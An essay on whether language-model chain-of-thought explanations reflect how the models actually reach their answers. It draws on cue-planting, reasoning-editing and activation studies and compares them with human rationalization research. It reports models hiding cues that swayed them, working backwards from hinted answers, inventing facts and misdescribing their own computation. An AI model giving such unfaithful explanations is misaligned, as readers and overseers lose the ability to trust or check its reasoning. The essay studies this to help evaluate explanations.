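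A reader can learn much more from some of these patterns than from others. If a model picks a release date to fit its answer, the reader learns nothing from the date beyond the answer itself. If the reasoning stays the same and only the final word is wrong, the reader still learns what the model recalls about the two films and can correct the conclusion. The reversed question is useful here because it shows whether the stated facts change when the answer the model leans towards requires different ones. This comes close to measuring how often the model fabricates facts, at least on the questions it gets wrong in this way.

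Arcuschin and colleagues raise another possible explanation for their results. A change in wording may lead the model to recall different facts, which then determine its answer. In that case, the reasoning would be faithful but the memory unreliable. As evidence against this, they point out that the leanings are systematic across whole groups of questions, and that they could partly predict them from the model's internal state before it began to reason. They don't claim to have settled whether the leaning or the recalled facts came first. The distinction hardly matters to a reader who wants to know the release date, because the date is unreliable either way.

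### Cutting or altering the reasoning

A tester who can edit a model's chain of thought can check whether the answer depends on it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four edits on a 175-billion-parameter model. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the reasoning, or replaced it with dots.

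The effect of cutting the reasoning depended on the task. On algebra problems, the model's answer with full reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without any reasoning, so it had little need for it. On a set of logic questions, the reasoning influenced the answer more than on any task except algebra, yet it raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

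Rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the benefit of reasoning did not come from the extra computing time alone. Rewording the text left performance about the same, so the original wording probably did not carry hidden information that the model used.

If the answer stays the same after a tester edits a step, the step may still describe something the model did. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the square root of 144. Deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" leaves the answer at 12 because the model has several ways of reaching it, and the deleted line may accurately describe one of them. If the answer changes, the tester still can't be sure that the step mattered, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write and may simply confuse it.

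Removing a model's reasoning can also give the opposite result from replacing it with bad reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, a misleading argument for the opposite answer changed more than half the answers in every model. The models could answer without the reasoning, but it still influenced them when it was there. A tester who used only one of these methods would therefore conclude either that the reasoning had no effect or that it determined the answer, depending on the method.

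### Reading the answer before the reasoning

A tester with access to a model's internal activity can look for the answer before the model writes any reasoning. Cox and colleagues recorded that activity at the last point before the reasoning began. They averaged it separately for questions the model went on to answer yes and questions it went on to answer no, then used the difference between the two averages to predict its answers to new questions.

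They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. In all five models, the answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction. For Gemma 2 9B, whose results are below, that was also the task where reasoning helped most:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC for predicting the answer beforehand |
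|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

An answer that can be predicted before the reasoning may not be settled yet. On the sports questions, replacing Gemma 2 9B's reasoning with dots changed 52% of a sample of 50 correct answers, even though the answers were highly predictable beforehand. The dots may have confused the model, or its early state may have only favored an answer that the reasoning then confirmed.

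To test whether the early state influences the answer, Cox and colleagues pushed the model's activity towards the opposite answer while it wrote. The answers often flipped, and more often than after equally strong pushes in random directions. The model justified the flipped answers in two main ways. It made up a false fact, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, or it stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

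A reader of the second kind of explanation can ignore the conclusion and use the facts, which still support the right answer, while a reader of the first kind has to know or look up who Messi is. Neither explanation is faithful, because both follow from an answer the experimenters imposed, but only the second is a good source of evidence.

Predicting the answer early does not by itself show that the model invented its reasons, since both may come from something it already knew, such as that Messi is a footballer. The flipped answers show only that the reasons can also follow the decision when something strong enough pushes the decision the wrong way.

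*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) examines an early commitment that nobody had planted. In the test question, a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In 210 attempts, the model Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Long reasoning barely helped. The model weighed distance, weather and effort sensibly, and in one typical attempt its reasoning nearly reached the question of where the car was, then moved on.

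To look inside the model, Jo used a second language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Just before the recommendation appeared, the second model answered "walk" in 10 of 16 attempts that ended in walking and in 5 of the 6 it examined that ended in driving, compared with 17% of the time for unrelated text. If those readings are right, the model being studied leaned towards walking but sometimes reasoned its way to driving, so its early leaning did not determine the answer. The samples are small, and the second model's accuracy depends on how the question is worded. On text that already contained the recommendation to walk, it found the answer in 11 of 16 cases when the question offered the choice of "walk or drive", but in only 2 of 16 when the question was open.

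An easier alternative to reading the model's internal state is to ask for an answer with no reasoning and measure how confident the model is. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* did this with small models. When Mistral-7B was confident before reasoning, its reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options and was more likely to support the original answer. Each point in such an explanation may be true, but the explanation mostly presents one side, so the absence of counterarguments is weak evidence that none exist.

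### Reasoning can steer an answer and still hide the cue

It is natural to assume that an explanation which omits the real cause played no part in the decision. Two studies show otherwise.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, interrupted models after each step of reasoning and measured the probability each model then gave to its eventual answer. The reasoning is influencing the answer if this probability climbs, and has little effect if it is high from the start and stays flat. The researchers also planted cues and noted which explanations acknowledged them.

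The researchers expected explanations that hid a cue to have little effect on the answer, with the suggested answer already highly probable before the first step. But in small models trained to imitate the output of a stronger reasoning model, the probability of the suggested answer often rose during reasoning that never mentioned the cue, so the reasoning steered the answer while hiding the cause. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the probability was high and roughly flat even when the reasoning openly acknowledged the cue, so the reasoning had little effect on the answer.

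Zaman and Srivastava tested the first possibility more directly. They took reasoning that a model had written with the cue present but without mentioning it, and gave it back to the model with the original question and no cue. The cue could then affect the answer only through the text. With the professor cue, the probability of the suggested answer still rose in all three small models and on every task. Part of this rise may come from texts that end by naming the suggested answer, but even then the cue influenced the answer through the text.

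An explanation can help produce an answer while omitting what shaped it, even if it contains no hidden message. Suppose a professor suggests answer B, and the suggestion leads the model to list considerations that favour B. Each may be relevant and true, and the model may need to write them out to reach B. If it does, removing the text would change the answer, so the explanation would pass an editing test. It would still fail a cue test because it doesn't mention the professor's suggestion.

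The two results are compatible because editing the text measures how much it influences the answer, while planting a cue measures whether the model reports one cause of the answer.

### What each kind of unfaithfulness leaves the reader

Unfaithful explanations accompany wrong answers more often than faithful ones do, but the link is weak. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful.

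| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 605 | 189 |
| Unfaithful | 185 | 204 |

In these counts, 67% of all answers are right, compared with 48% of those whose explanations were labeled unfaithful. The label "unfaithful" has a likelihood ratio of about 0.45 for the claim that the answer is right, much the same as a failed trial has for the claim that the monitor is good. Even this may overstate the link between unfaithful explanations and wrong answers, because the experts could not see how the models computed their answers. They relied on visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations, which are also signs of poor reasoning.

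What a reader can learn from an unfaithful explanation depends partly on how it is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues sort the evidence into three kinds of failure and say what a reader may still conclude from each. These conclusions are a good starting point, but each is open to dispute.

| Failure | What is wrong with the explanation | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalisation | It omits a real cause and gives reasons that did not produce the answer | Actively misleading |
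| Silent error correction | It contains a mistake that the model fixed without saying so | Partly useful, because the answer is right although the stated route may be wrong |
| Latent shortcuts | It leaves out a quicker route that the model used | Useful after checking, because it is incomplete but not false |

When a model adopts a professor's suggestion but gives other reasons for its answer, the reader gets a wrong idea of what influenced the answer and what it would have been without the suggestion. It is fair to call the explanation "actively misleading" about those things, but the phrase is too strong for a reader who wants the right answer. Testers usually plant suggestions that differ from the model's own answer and are therefore often wrong, so the models in these experiments end up arguing for errors. In ordinary use, a professor's suggestion is often right, and a true fact cited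 to support it is still true even if the suggestion prompted the model to look for it. But a model that will argue for whatever it is given provides little evidence merely by producing an argument, so the reader has to rely on the facts in it that can be checked.

**A derivation worked backwards.** Barez and colleagues also class this as bias-driven rationalisation, but the reader learns less from it. In an experiment by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which then gave 4. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 and chosen 0.8 to reach it. The 0.8 is therefore not independent support for the answer, although a reader may take it as such because the explanation looks like a calculation. If the hint had been 3, the model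 would presumably have written 0.6. A reader who already knows the answer learns nothing more from the 0.8, although anyone with a calculator can check whether it is right.

A model sometimes makes an error in its explanation and then corrects it without saying so. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later. Arcuschin and colleagues found a real case in which GPT-4o wrote the impossible equation y = 2 × y in a problem about bananas, then continued with the correct y = 2 × 70 = 140. A reader can see that something is wrong without access to the model, and can often repair the step. But the contradiction doesn't show that the final answer is correct. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for silent corrections only in solutions that had reached the right answer, because in a wrong solution it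 is hard to tell an unfaithful step from a mistaken one. A reader who finds a contradiction in a new solution doesn't know whether the model corrected an error or made another.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Its internal activity combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When they asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is a wrong description of the model's own computation, so "incomplete but not false" seems too generous. But the method is a correct way to add 36 and 59, and the reader can use it to confirm in a few seconds that the sum is 95.

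The same category in Barez and colleagues' table also includes solutions to hard competition problems in which the model jumps to the right answer by an illogical step. A reader can't use those explanations to confirm the answer. The verdict on latent shortcuts doesn't separate explanations whose stated steps work from those whose steps don't, which is the useful distinction.

In extreme cases, people explain choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Sometimes the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed most of the swaps and explained a preference they had not expressed, an effect known as choice blindness.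 Some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

The earrings can't have caused the original choice, because the chosen face had none. But they are in the photograph the participant is holding, so a listener who can't see it learns something true about it. A participant who praises a warm smile might be reporting a taste that influenced the original choice or just describing the photograph, and the listener can't tell which.

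Barez and colleagues cite a related finding about patients in whom the two halves of the brain can't communicate normally. The half that controls speech will explain an action that the other half began, although it has no access to the cause, much like the clinic's press officer, who knows what the clinic bought but nothing about the trial. A listener who saw the action learns nothing more about why it happened from the patient's explanation.

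## Checking whether the conclusion can be defended

A reader given the factors 83 and 97 can see that 8,051 isn't prime without knowing where the factors came from. The same goes for any argument that a reader can check completely, because a sound argument supports its conclusion whoever thought of it and whatever their motive. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) illustrate this view in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* before disputing it. In their example, it doesn't matter if the structure of benzene came to someone in a dream, as long as they can defend it to their peers afterwards.

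However, readers can disregard an explanation's origin only if they have checked the explanation, not just found it convincing. Few explanations are as easy to check as a multiplication.

### What a check has to cover

Suppose a medical model diagnoses Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of certain hormones, and explains that the patient's blood is low in sodium and high in potassium. The doctor can confirm both facts in the blood results. To check that the conclusion follows, she can confirm in a textbook that the disease often causes this pattern. But if the patient takes spironolactone, a drug that can cause the same pattern, the explanation omits a fact that weakens it. The doctor will notice only if she reads the rest of the patient's record.

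Omissions like this matter because an agent can mislead without stating anything false. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which falsehoods persuaded people no better than true facts chosen to favour one side. Looking up each claim would have exposed the falsehoods but not the selection.

Jason D'Cruz's *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense* lists the tactics people use to justify a conclusion they have already settled on. They cite considerations that only seem relevant, give relevant ones too much weight, or rely on claims that are hard to verify. Following the steps of the argument can expose irrelevant considerations and sometimes exaggerated ones. This check fails when claims are hard to verify, and a reader who gives such claims the benefit of the doubt has stopped checking the argument.

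In one of D'Cruz's examples, a journal rejects Fred's paper, and the reviewers explain its faults in detail. Fred tells himself that his work is too original for them, that nobody can read everything, and that they may be planning to steal his ideas. His friends could hardly disprove the last claim. But his story has to be plausible, so he couldn't blame the rejection on his choice of font, for example. D'Cruz points out that someone in his position may fail to find a plausible story. Checking whether a conclusion can be defended can therefore be informative even about people who rationalize as Fred does, because some conclusions are harder to defend than others.

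### How much a passed check is worth

The value of a passed check depends on how often arguments for false conclusions would also pass. If arguments for true conclusions pass a reader's check 90% of the time and arguments for false ones pass 30% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3. For a reader who started at 50%, a pass should raise the probability that the conclusion is true to 75%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7 = 1/7 and should lower that reader's probability from 50% to 12.5%.

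These figures apply only if the agent wrote one argument and showed it. An agent that has already settled on its conclusion may discard a failed argument and write another. If it writes ten drafts and shows one that passes, the reader learns only that at least one of the ten passed. For a true conclusion, this is almost certain. For a false one, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, so at least one passes about 97.2% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1/0.972, or about 1.03.

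| Drafts written | Chance that at least one passes if the conclusion is true | Chance that at least one passes if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3.00 | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 1.94 | 66% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 83% | 1.20 | 55% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

The written argument may be identical in every row. A reader who mistakes a tenth draft for a first will be 75% confident in the conclusion when they should be 51% confident.

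The calculation treats the drafts as independent, but real drafts often aren't. If ten drafts rest on the same false blood result, they will tend to fail together, and the ratio will stay closer to 3. However, an agent that knows why a draft failed can avoid that fault in the next one, which may push the ratio towards 1 even faster.

A stricter check stays informative after more drafts. If only 1% of arguments for false conclusions could pass, a pass on the first draft would have a likelihood ratio of 90, and a pass after ten drafts would still have a ratio of about 10. The doctor's check is much looser, so it matters to her how many explanations the model tried before giving her one.

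A reader who sees all the drafts can recover the lost information. With the pass rates above, if seven of ten drafts pass, the combined likelihood ratio is about 6.4 in favour of the conclusion, but if six pass, it is about 0.3, which counts against the conclusion. Someone who asks a model for ten separate explanations and checks them all learns far more than someone who sees only the best one.

Whether an explanation is post-hoc affects how long the agent is likely to keep looking for a sound argument, though not whether any given argument is sound. To test whether an explanation is post-hoc, Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest asking whether the person would have stayed about as confident without the stated justification, either by finding another or by giving up trying to justify the belief. Someone who would have stayed as confident is likely to draft many arguments for the same conclusion.

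People sometimes revise their justifications in front of others. In a study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, as Schwitzgebel and Ellis recount it, participants heard about a brother and sister who secretly had sex once, used two forms of birth control and felt closer afterwards. Most judged it wrong. When the experimenter reminded them of the birth control, those who had cited birth defects switched to saying that it would harm the relationship, and when that failed too, they tried something else. Some ended by saying that they simply knew it was wrong. Other researchers dispute what the study shows about moral judgment. But a listener to such a conversation can take the failed arguments into account, which someone who read only a participant's last unanswered reason could not do.

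### Whether listeners use the evidence in explanations

The pass rates of 90% and 30% are invented, but an experiment on financial decisions gives some idea of how real listeners perform. In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2026) had participants answer 15 questions about money and record themselves explaining the reasoning behind each answer, which produced over 6,900 explanations. Topics included compound interest and whether actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments, do better after costs than passive funds, which follow the market. Each question had a correct answer or one on which financial economists agree.

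The speakers gave their answers before recording their explanations, so the explanations were at least composed after the fact. Graeber and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations were faithful, but they gave speakers a reason to be helpful. A speaker's chance of a bonus rose if the person who heard the recording then answered correctly.

A separate group answered the same questions. They then learned a randomly chosen speaker's answer and could change their own. For some questions, chosen at random, they also heard the speaker's explanation. The difference between the two conditions shows what the explanation added to the answer alone.

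The detailed figures come from the April 2024 version of the paper. Seeing only the speaker's answer raised the share of correct answers from 55.4% to 59.5%. Hearing the explanation as well raised it from 55.2% to 62.7%. The 2024 abstract described this as a strong improvement in accuracy, while the February 2026 version says more cautiously that explanations "somewhat" improve it.

The gain came entirely from disagreements in which the speaker was right and the listener was wrong. Explanations made those listeners more likely to give up their answer, but they did not make listeners who were right less likely to give up theirs when the speaker was wrong.

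| | Switched after seeing only the speaker's answer | Switched after also hearing the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Listener wrong, speaker right | 42.8% | 55.8% |
| Listener right, speaker wrong | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Explanations therefore helped to spread truths but did not curb the spread of falsehoods. Graeber and colleagues found this asymmetry in 14 of the 15 tasks, and among both listeners who were sure of their first answer and those who were not. If switching to the speaker's answer means accepting it, listeners accepted right answers 1.9 times as often as wrong ones without an explanation and 2.4 times as often with one. These ratios partly reflect differences between the listeners, since those who heard a wrong answer already had the right one and may have known more about finance.

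The explanations contained much better evidence than the listeners used. Graeber and colleagues sorted the explanations by the best argument in each. A sound argument had true premises and a conclusion that followed from them, although the appendix, *Annotation Scheme and Survey Instructions for "Explanations"* (2025), allows that the premises might not be quite sufficient. A fallacious argument was relevant but had a false premise or a conclusion that didn't follow. An irrelevant argument had nothing to do with the question. For example, one speaker preferred active funds because "actively sounds better than passively".

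| Best argument in the explanation | Speaker right | Speaker wrong | Likelihood ratio for "the speaker is right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 55.8% | 4.7% | 11.9 |
| None | 16.0% | 21.8% | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant | 17.7% | 22.6% | 0.78 |
| Fallacious | 10.5% | 51.0% | 0.21 |

The shares cover only the cases in which listener and speaker disagreed. A listener who could recognise a sound argument would have had evidence four times as strong as a pass in the 90% and 30% example, and hearing a fallacious argument should have made a listener with the right answer more confident in it. The figures overstate what an ordinary listener could do, because the researchers knew the right answers when they classified the arguments. Still, a listener wouldn't have needed much expertise on some questions. On the question about managed funds, 57.2% of the explanations for the wrong answer argued that active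 managers can react quickly to the market, compared with 2.9% of those for the right answer. Yet this argument was among the most persuasive, raising the rate at which listeners adopted the wrong answer by more than 20 percentage points.

Explanations for right answers persuaded people more than explanations for wrong ones, but versions of the paper account for this differently. In the February 2026 version, Graeber and colleagues attribute 60% of the asymmetry to differences in content, since explanations for true answers were richer and contained better arguments. The speakers' and listeners' personal characteristics played a minor role. Another 2026 version emphasizes how speakers expressed their reasoning. It reports that explanations for truths were more detailed, structured and articulate, that listeners followed richer explanations whether or not the answer was right, and that this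 gap accounted for about 60% of the asymmetry. In the 2024 analysis, the quality of the arguments explained at most 25%.

The words mattered more than the tone of voice. People who read a transcript of the explanation were 8.1 percentage points more likely to adopt a right answer than people who saw only the answer. That effect was 62% as large as the effect of hearing the recording. Adding the speaker's stated confidence to the answer made no significant difference, so the explanations gave people something beyond a confidence rating.

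Another experiment in the second 2026 version varied the richness of the language. Richer wording made listeners more likely to adopt the answer, even when independent human judges thought the arguments were identical. Listeners seem to have treated detail as a sign of truth instead of checking the argument. Detail did correlate with truth in this experiment, because people who know why an answer is right usually have more to say about it.

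The correlation may not hold elsewhere. Graeber and colleagues warn that it could weaken or even reverse when speakers want to persuade or have an emotional stake in the answer, as with conspiracy theories, which can be very detailed. It probably also weakens when the speaker is a language model, because a model can write a detailed and orderly explanation for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one. Listeners who take detail and order as signs of knowledge would then trust the model more than they should.

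Evidence can help people check a claim. *Can this new way to fight misinformation work*, from the Smith School of Business, describes experiments in which more than 1,000 participants judged 22 news claims, some true and some false, either unaided or with evidence from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Clear, relevant evidence improved their ability to tell true claims from false by six or seven percentage points. That gain is modest given that they had the relevant evidence in front of them, but they still had to reason from it to a verdict.

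The timing of the check also matters. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) gave participants false information and measured how much of its effect on their beliefs remained. False numbers had little or no effect, but false stories continued to influence beliefs substantially. The doctor who reads a vivid but mistaken account of her patient's illness may therefore not return to her original opinion when she discovers the mistake. She would do better to check the facts or form her own view of the patient before taking in the story.

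### When the agent knows it will have to give reasons

In the cases so far, the agent has made its decision and then looked for a defence. An agent that knows beforehand that it will need a defence may decide differently. In that case, the need for an explanation affects the decision, even though the explanation is written later.

Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, gives a formal account of this. Her agent has a true preference, which ranks the options by how much the agent actually likes them. It also has a set of justifications, which are rankings that it thinks a good and reasonable person might hold. An option is justifiable if it comes out on top of the available list under at least one of these rankings. The agent then chooses the justifiable option that it likes best. In symbols, if A is the list of options and M(A) is the set of justifiable options in it, the choice c(A)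 is

c(A) = the best option in M(A) according to the true preference.

Suppose a clinic manager has to choose one of three blood-pressure monitors and explain her choice to the board. A friend sells the Alder and a former colleague sells the Cedar, so she likes the Alder best, then the Cedar, then the Birch. The board would accept either of two justifications, that the monitor is the most accurate or that it is the cheapest.

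| Monitor | Accurate readings | Price | Manager's own ranking | Best on accuracy? | Best on price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80% | $500 | 1 | No | No |
| Birch | 95% | $450 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Cedar | 75% | $200 | 2 | No | Yes |

Left to herself, she would buy the Alder. But the Birch is both more accurate and cheaper, so the board wouldn't accept any argument for the Alder, even one that balanced accuracy against price. That leaves the Birch and the Cedar. She prefers the Cedar, buys it, and tells the board it was the cheapest.

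Her statement is true, and the board can check it against the price list. It is also unfaithful, because she chose the Cedar over the Birch to favour a former colleague. If the Cedar had been the most accurate and the Birch the cheapest, she would still have bought the Cedar and praised its accuracy. The board learns that her choice can be defended on one acceptable ground, but not whether she cares about price.

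The requirement prevented the purchase that was hardest to defend, but it didn't necessarily improve the result. If the clinic cared only about accuracy, it would end up with a monitor that is right 75% of the time, instead of the 80% one that the manager's unchecked favouritism would have given it. If the board had announced beforehand that it would accept only accuracy as a reason, the manager could have justified only the Birch. Ridout extends her model to cover such differences by letting the set of justifications shrink as the pressure to find a good one grows.

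Which choices the requirement rules out also depends on the shortlist. If the Birch had not been on it, the Alder would have been the most accurate monitor available, and the manager would have had a good excuse to buy it. Removing the Alder while the Birch is still there changes nothing. Ridout makes this property the central axiom of her model. A manager who must justify her choice but also draws up the shortlist can get the Alder by leaving the Birch off, so the board would learn more by checking the shortlist than by checking her reasons.

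Ridout uses the model to explain a series of experiments. In one from 1979, people chose between two rooms showing films. One room was empty and the other had a person in a wheelchair in it. People typically chose the empty room when the films were different, but not when they were the same. A preference for one film gave them an acceptable reason to avoid the stranger, and without that reason they felt unable to do so.

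A hiring study by Norton and colleagues (2004) has the same structure as the manager's purchase. Participants chose between a man and a woman for a job that men traditionally do. In one version the man had more education and the woman more experience, and in the other these were swapped. Participants favoured the man in both versions, denied that gender had played a part, and cited whichever qualification he had more of. Each explanation was accurate about the candidates and would have passed a check, so the bias showed only when the researchers compared the two versions.

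Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a similar result from an experiment on university admissions. Some applicants had high test scores and mediocre school records, and others the reverse. Participants who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to judge applicants more negatively if they were Black. They also tended to rate whichever criterion the Black applicant was weaker on as the more important one. In both experiments, each candidate was better on one acceptable criterion, so every option was justifiable in Ridout's sense, and having to give reasons could not rule out either choice.

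Timing can remove some of these excuses. Ridout reports that Gneezy and colleagues (2016) offered participants bribes to pick a particular joke as the funniest or to recommend a particular investment. The bribes influenced their choices only if they saw them before evaluating the options. Participants who had already formed a view apparently couldn't persuade themselves that the option with the larger bribe was better.

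Haisley and Weber (2010) removed an excuse in a different way. Participants could share money fairly with a stranger or take a large prize and leave the stranger with a gamble for a small one. They tended to share when the stranger's odds were known and to take the large prize when the odds were unknown, as if they thought unknown odds were good for the stranger. But when choosing between the two gambles for themselves, they preferred known odds. Those who had just made that choice tended not to use the unknown odds as an excuse, because they had already shown that they didn't believe in it.

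A board could apply both findings by asking the manager to rank her criteria before she sees the list of monitors, and to rate the monitors before she learns who sells them. Her explanation would then depend less on her ability to find reasons and more on the monitors.

People can also avoid the need for reasons by delegating. Ridout cites a finding by Hamman and colleagues (2010) that participants made blatantly selfish decisions when someone else carried them out. A manager who leaves the purchase to a consultant with known tastes may get the Alder without having to defend it.

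The experiments Ridout discusses mostly vary the options, the incentives or the order of events, not whether participants have to write down their reasons. They support her account of how people choose when they want to seem reasonable, but are only indirect evidence about what a formal duty to give reasons would achieve.

### The dispute over rationalization

Rationalization usually means giving reasons for an act or belief that differ from what really explains it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis define it more narrowly, as what happens when something that isn't a good ground for a conclusion, such as self-interest, makes a person favour it and then distorts their search for reasons to believe it. The person must also be at least somewhat sincere. Schwitzgebel and Ellis think that looking for reasons after forming a view is often respectable if the view had good grounds to begin with.

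In the main example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 note in her change instead of a $1 note. She notices and walks off with it, telling herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that he sold her wet papers last week, and that nearly everyone would keep the money. She would have thought it plainly wrong if someone else had done it.

Summers (2017), in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, argues that people can benefit from giving reasons for an act even when those reasons didn't motivate it. Giving a reason for one act commits them to treating it as a good reason in general, and the pressure to be consistent helps them work out which reasons they are prepared to act on. Invented reasons can also give meaning to choices that were merely permissible. Summers describes someone who gives up meat because a best friend has done so but explains the choice on ethical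 grounds. Over time, this person may come to find the ethical reasons convincing and avoid meat because of them, and the explanation then becomes faithful. He concedes that the downsides of rationalization may still outweigh these benefits.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that much of what people do comes from processes that don't involve reasoning, such as habits, and that these processes may contain useful information people can't state. By asking what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, a person can extract some of this information and use it in later reasoning. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction because it can improve that reasoning even though it attributes the action to reasons that didn't produce it.

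An experienced nurse might repeat a blood-pressure reading out of habit and, when a student asks why, say that the cuff looked loose. She may not have had that thought when she repeated the reading. But if the habit grew out of years of bad readings from loose cuffs, the student still learns something true and important about measuring blood pressure from the invented reason. The nurse can now also teach this lesson and apply it to other equipment.

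Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that rationalization has some benefits but argue that it does more harm than good to people's understanding. One harm is that a biased search for arguments often leaves a person with a false belief, or with more confidence in a true one than the evidence warrants, which is dangerous for someone deciding whether to convict a defendant. Suppose someone tries ten arguments, and only the tenth passes their own check. With the pass rates above, the conclusion is almost certainly false. But if they forget the nine failures and count the tenth argument as if it were the first, their confidence rises from 50% to 75%. Rationalizers can mislead themselves in the same way that they mislead a reader who sees only the final draft.

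The other main harm is to criticism. When people give their real reasons, others can challenge either the conclusion or the grounds for it. In Schwitzgebel and Ellis's example, someone expects the stock market to rise because a man on television said so. A listener with no opinion about the market can still point out that this is a poor reason. If the believer cites a different reason instead, refuting it won't weaken the belief, because the believer will simply look for another.

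In the earlier example, the third clinic's manager bought her monitor because two other clinics had, but in her report she credited her own successful trial. A colleague who reads the report may object that she tested too few patients. She could agree and still want the monitor. A much better objection might be that the second clinic belongs to the same company as the first and had no choice about what to buy, so its purchase was no evidence for the monitor. The colleague has no reason to raise this, because the report never mentions the other clinics.

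Rationalizers can protect themselves from criticism by replacing refuted reasons, but the refuted reasons are still evidence against the conclusion for a listener who remembers them, even if they never supported the belief. If someone's first two arguments fail the listener's check and the third passes, the pass rates used earlier give a likelihood ratio of 1/7 × 1/7 × 3, or about 0.06. The listener should then think the conclusion quite unlikely, even though the third argument passed and the person defending the conclusion is as confident as ever.

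A defender of rationalization can reply that a field may benefit from stubborn advocates who give unpopular theories their best defence, because colleagues will reject the bad arguments and keep the good ones. Schwitzgebel and Ellis reasonably doubt that this works in moral philosophy, where the quality of an argument is hard to judge and people's biases may favour the same conclusions. Ten philosophers who all want the same conclusion, and who each publish only arguments that survive scrutiny, resemble a single author with ten drafts. Advocates help more if they want different conclusions, since each then has a motive to find the faults that the others overlook.

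Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from rationalizing. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies, the order and wording of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers as much as other people, and the philosophers were at least as likely to endorse general principles afterwards that fitted their manipulated judgments. People also tend to think they are less biased than others, so looking inward for signs of rationalization may only make them more confident. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest that authors state what they would prefer to be true, write in dialogue with an opponent they respect, and seek out a wider range of views.

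Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what lies behind the decision. In his reply to commentators, Cushman distinguishes rationalization driven by a wish to reach a conclusion from rationalization that extracts information from other mental processes, and says the two have different functions and consequences. The nurse's habit reflected real experience, so making up a reason for it could recover something worth knowing. Dana's wish to keep $20 contained no information about whether keeping it was right. Schwitzgebel and Ellis would probably not call the nurse's explanation rationalization, since nothing distorted her search for a reason. A reader may not be able to tell the two kinds apart from the written explanation alone.

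It also matters whether anyone can check the stated reasons. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* illustrates this with Bob, who pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game. On the day of the game, there is a snowstorm. Seeing the game is worth $180 to him, but he would pay $200 to avoid the drive, so he should stay home. If he does, he has to admit that buying the ticket was a mistake. If he goes and tells himself that he loves basketball enough to value the game at $300 or more, the purchase looks sensible. In the model, Bob wants both to be satisfied and to see his earlier choice as right, and he drives through the storm if the second goal has more than one sixth of the weight.

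If the ticket were instead a financial contract that cost Bob $100 and would lose him another $20 if he used it in a snowstorm, he would let it lapse, because no acceptable taste makes losing $20 a good idea. He can exaggerate his love of basketball because nobody, including Bob, can easily check it, but anyone can check the arithmetic. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* also shows that invented reasons can make later decisions worse, contrary to what Cushman expects. Schwitzgebel and Ellis allow that questions with a formal solution leave less room for bias. Their case against rationalization is therefore strongest in ethics and matters of taste, and weakest in arithmetic, where the reader can ignore the author's motives.

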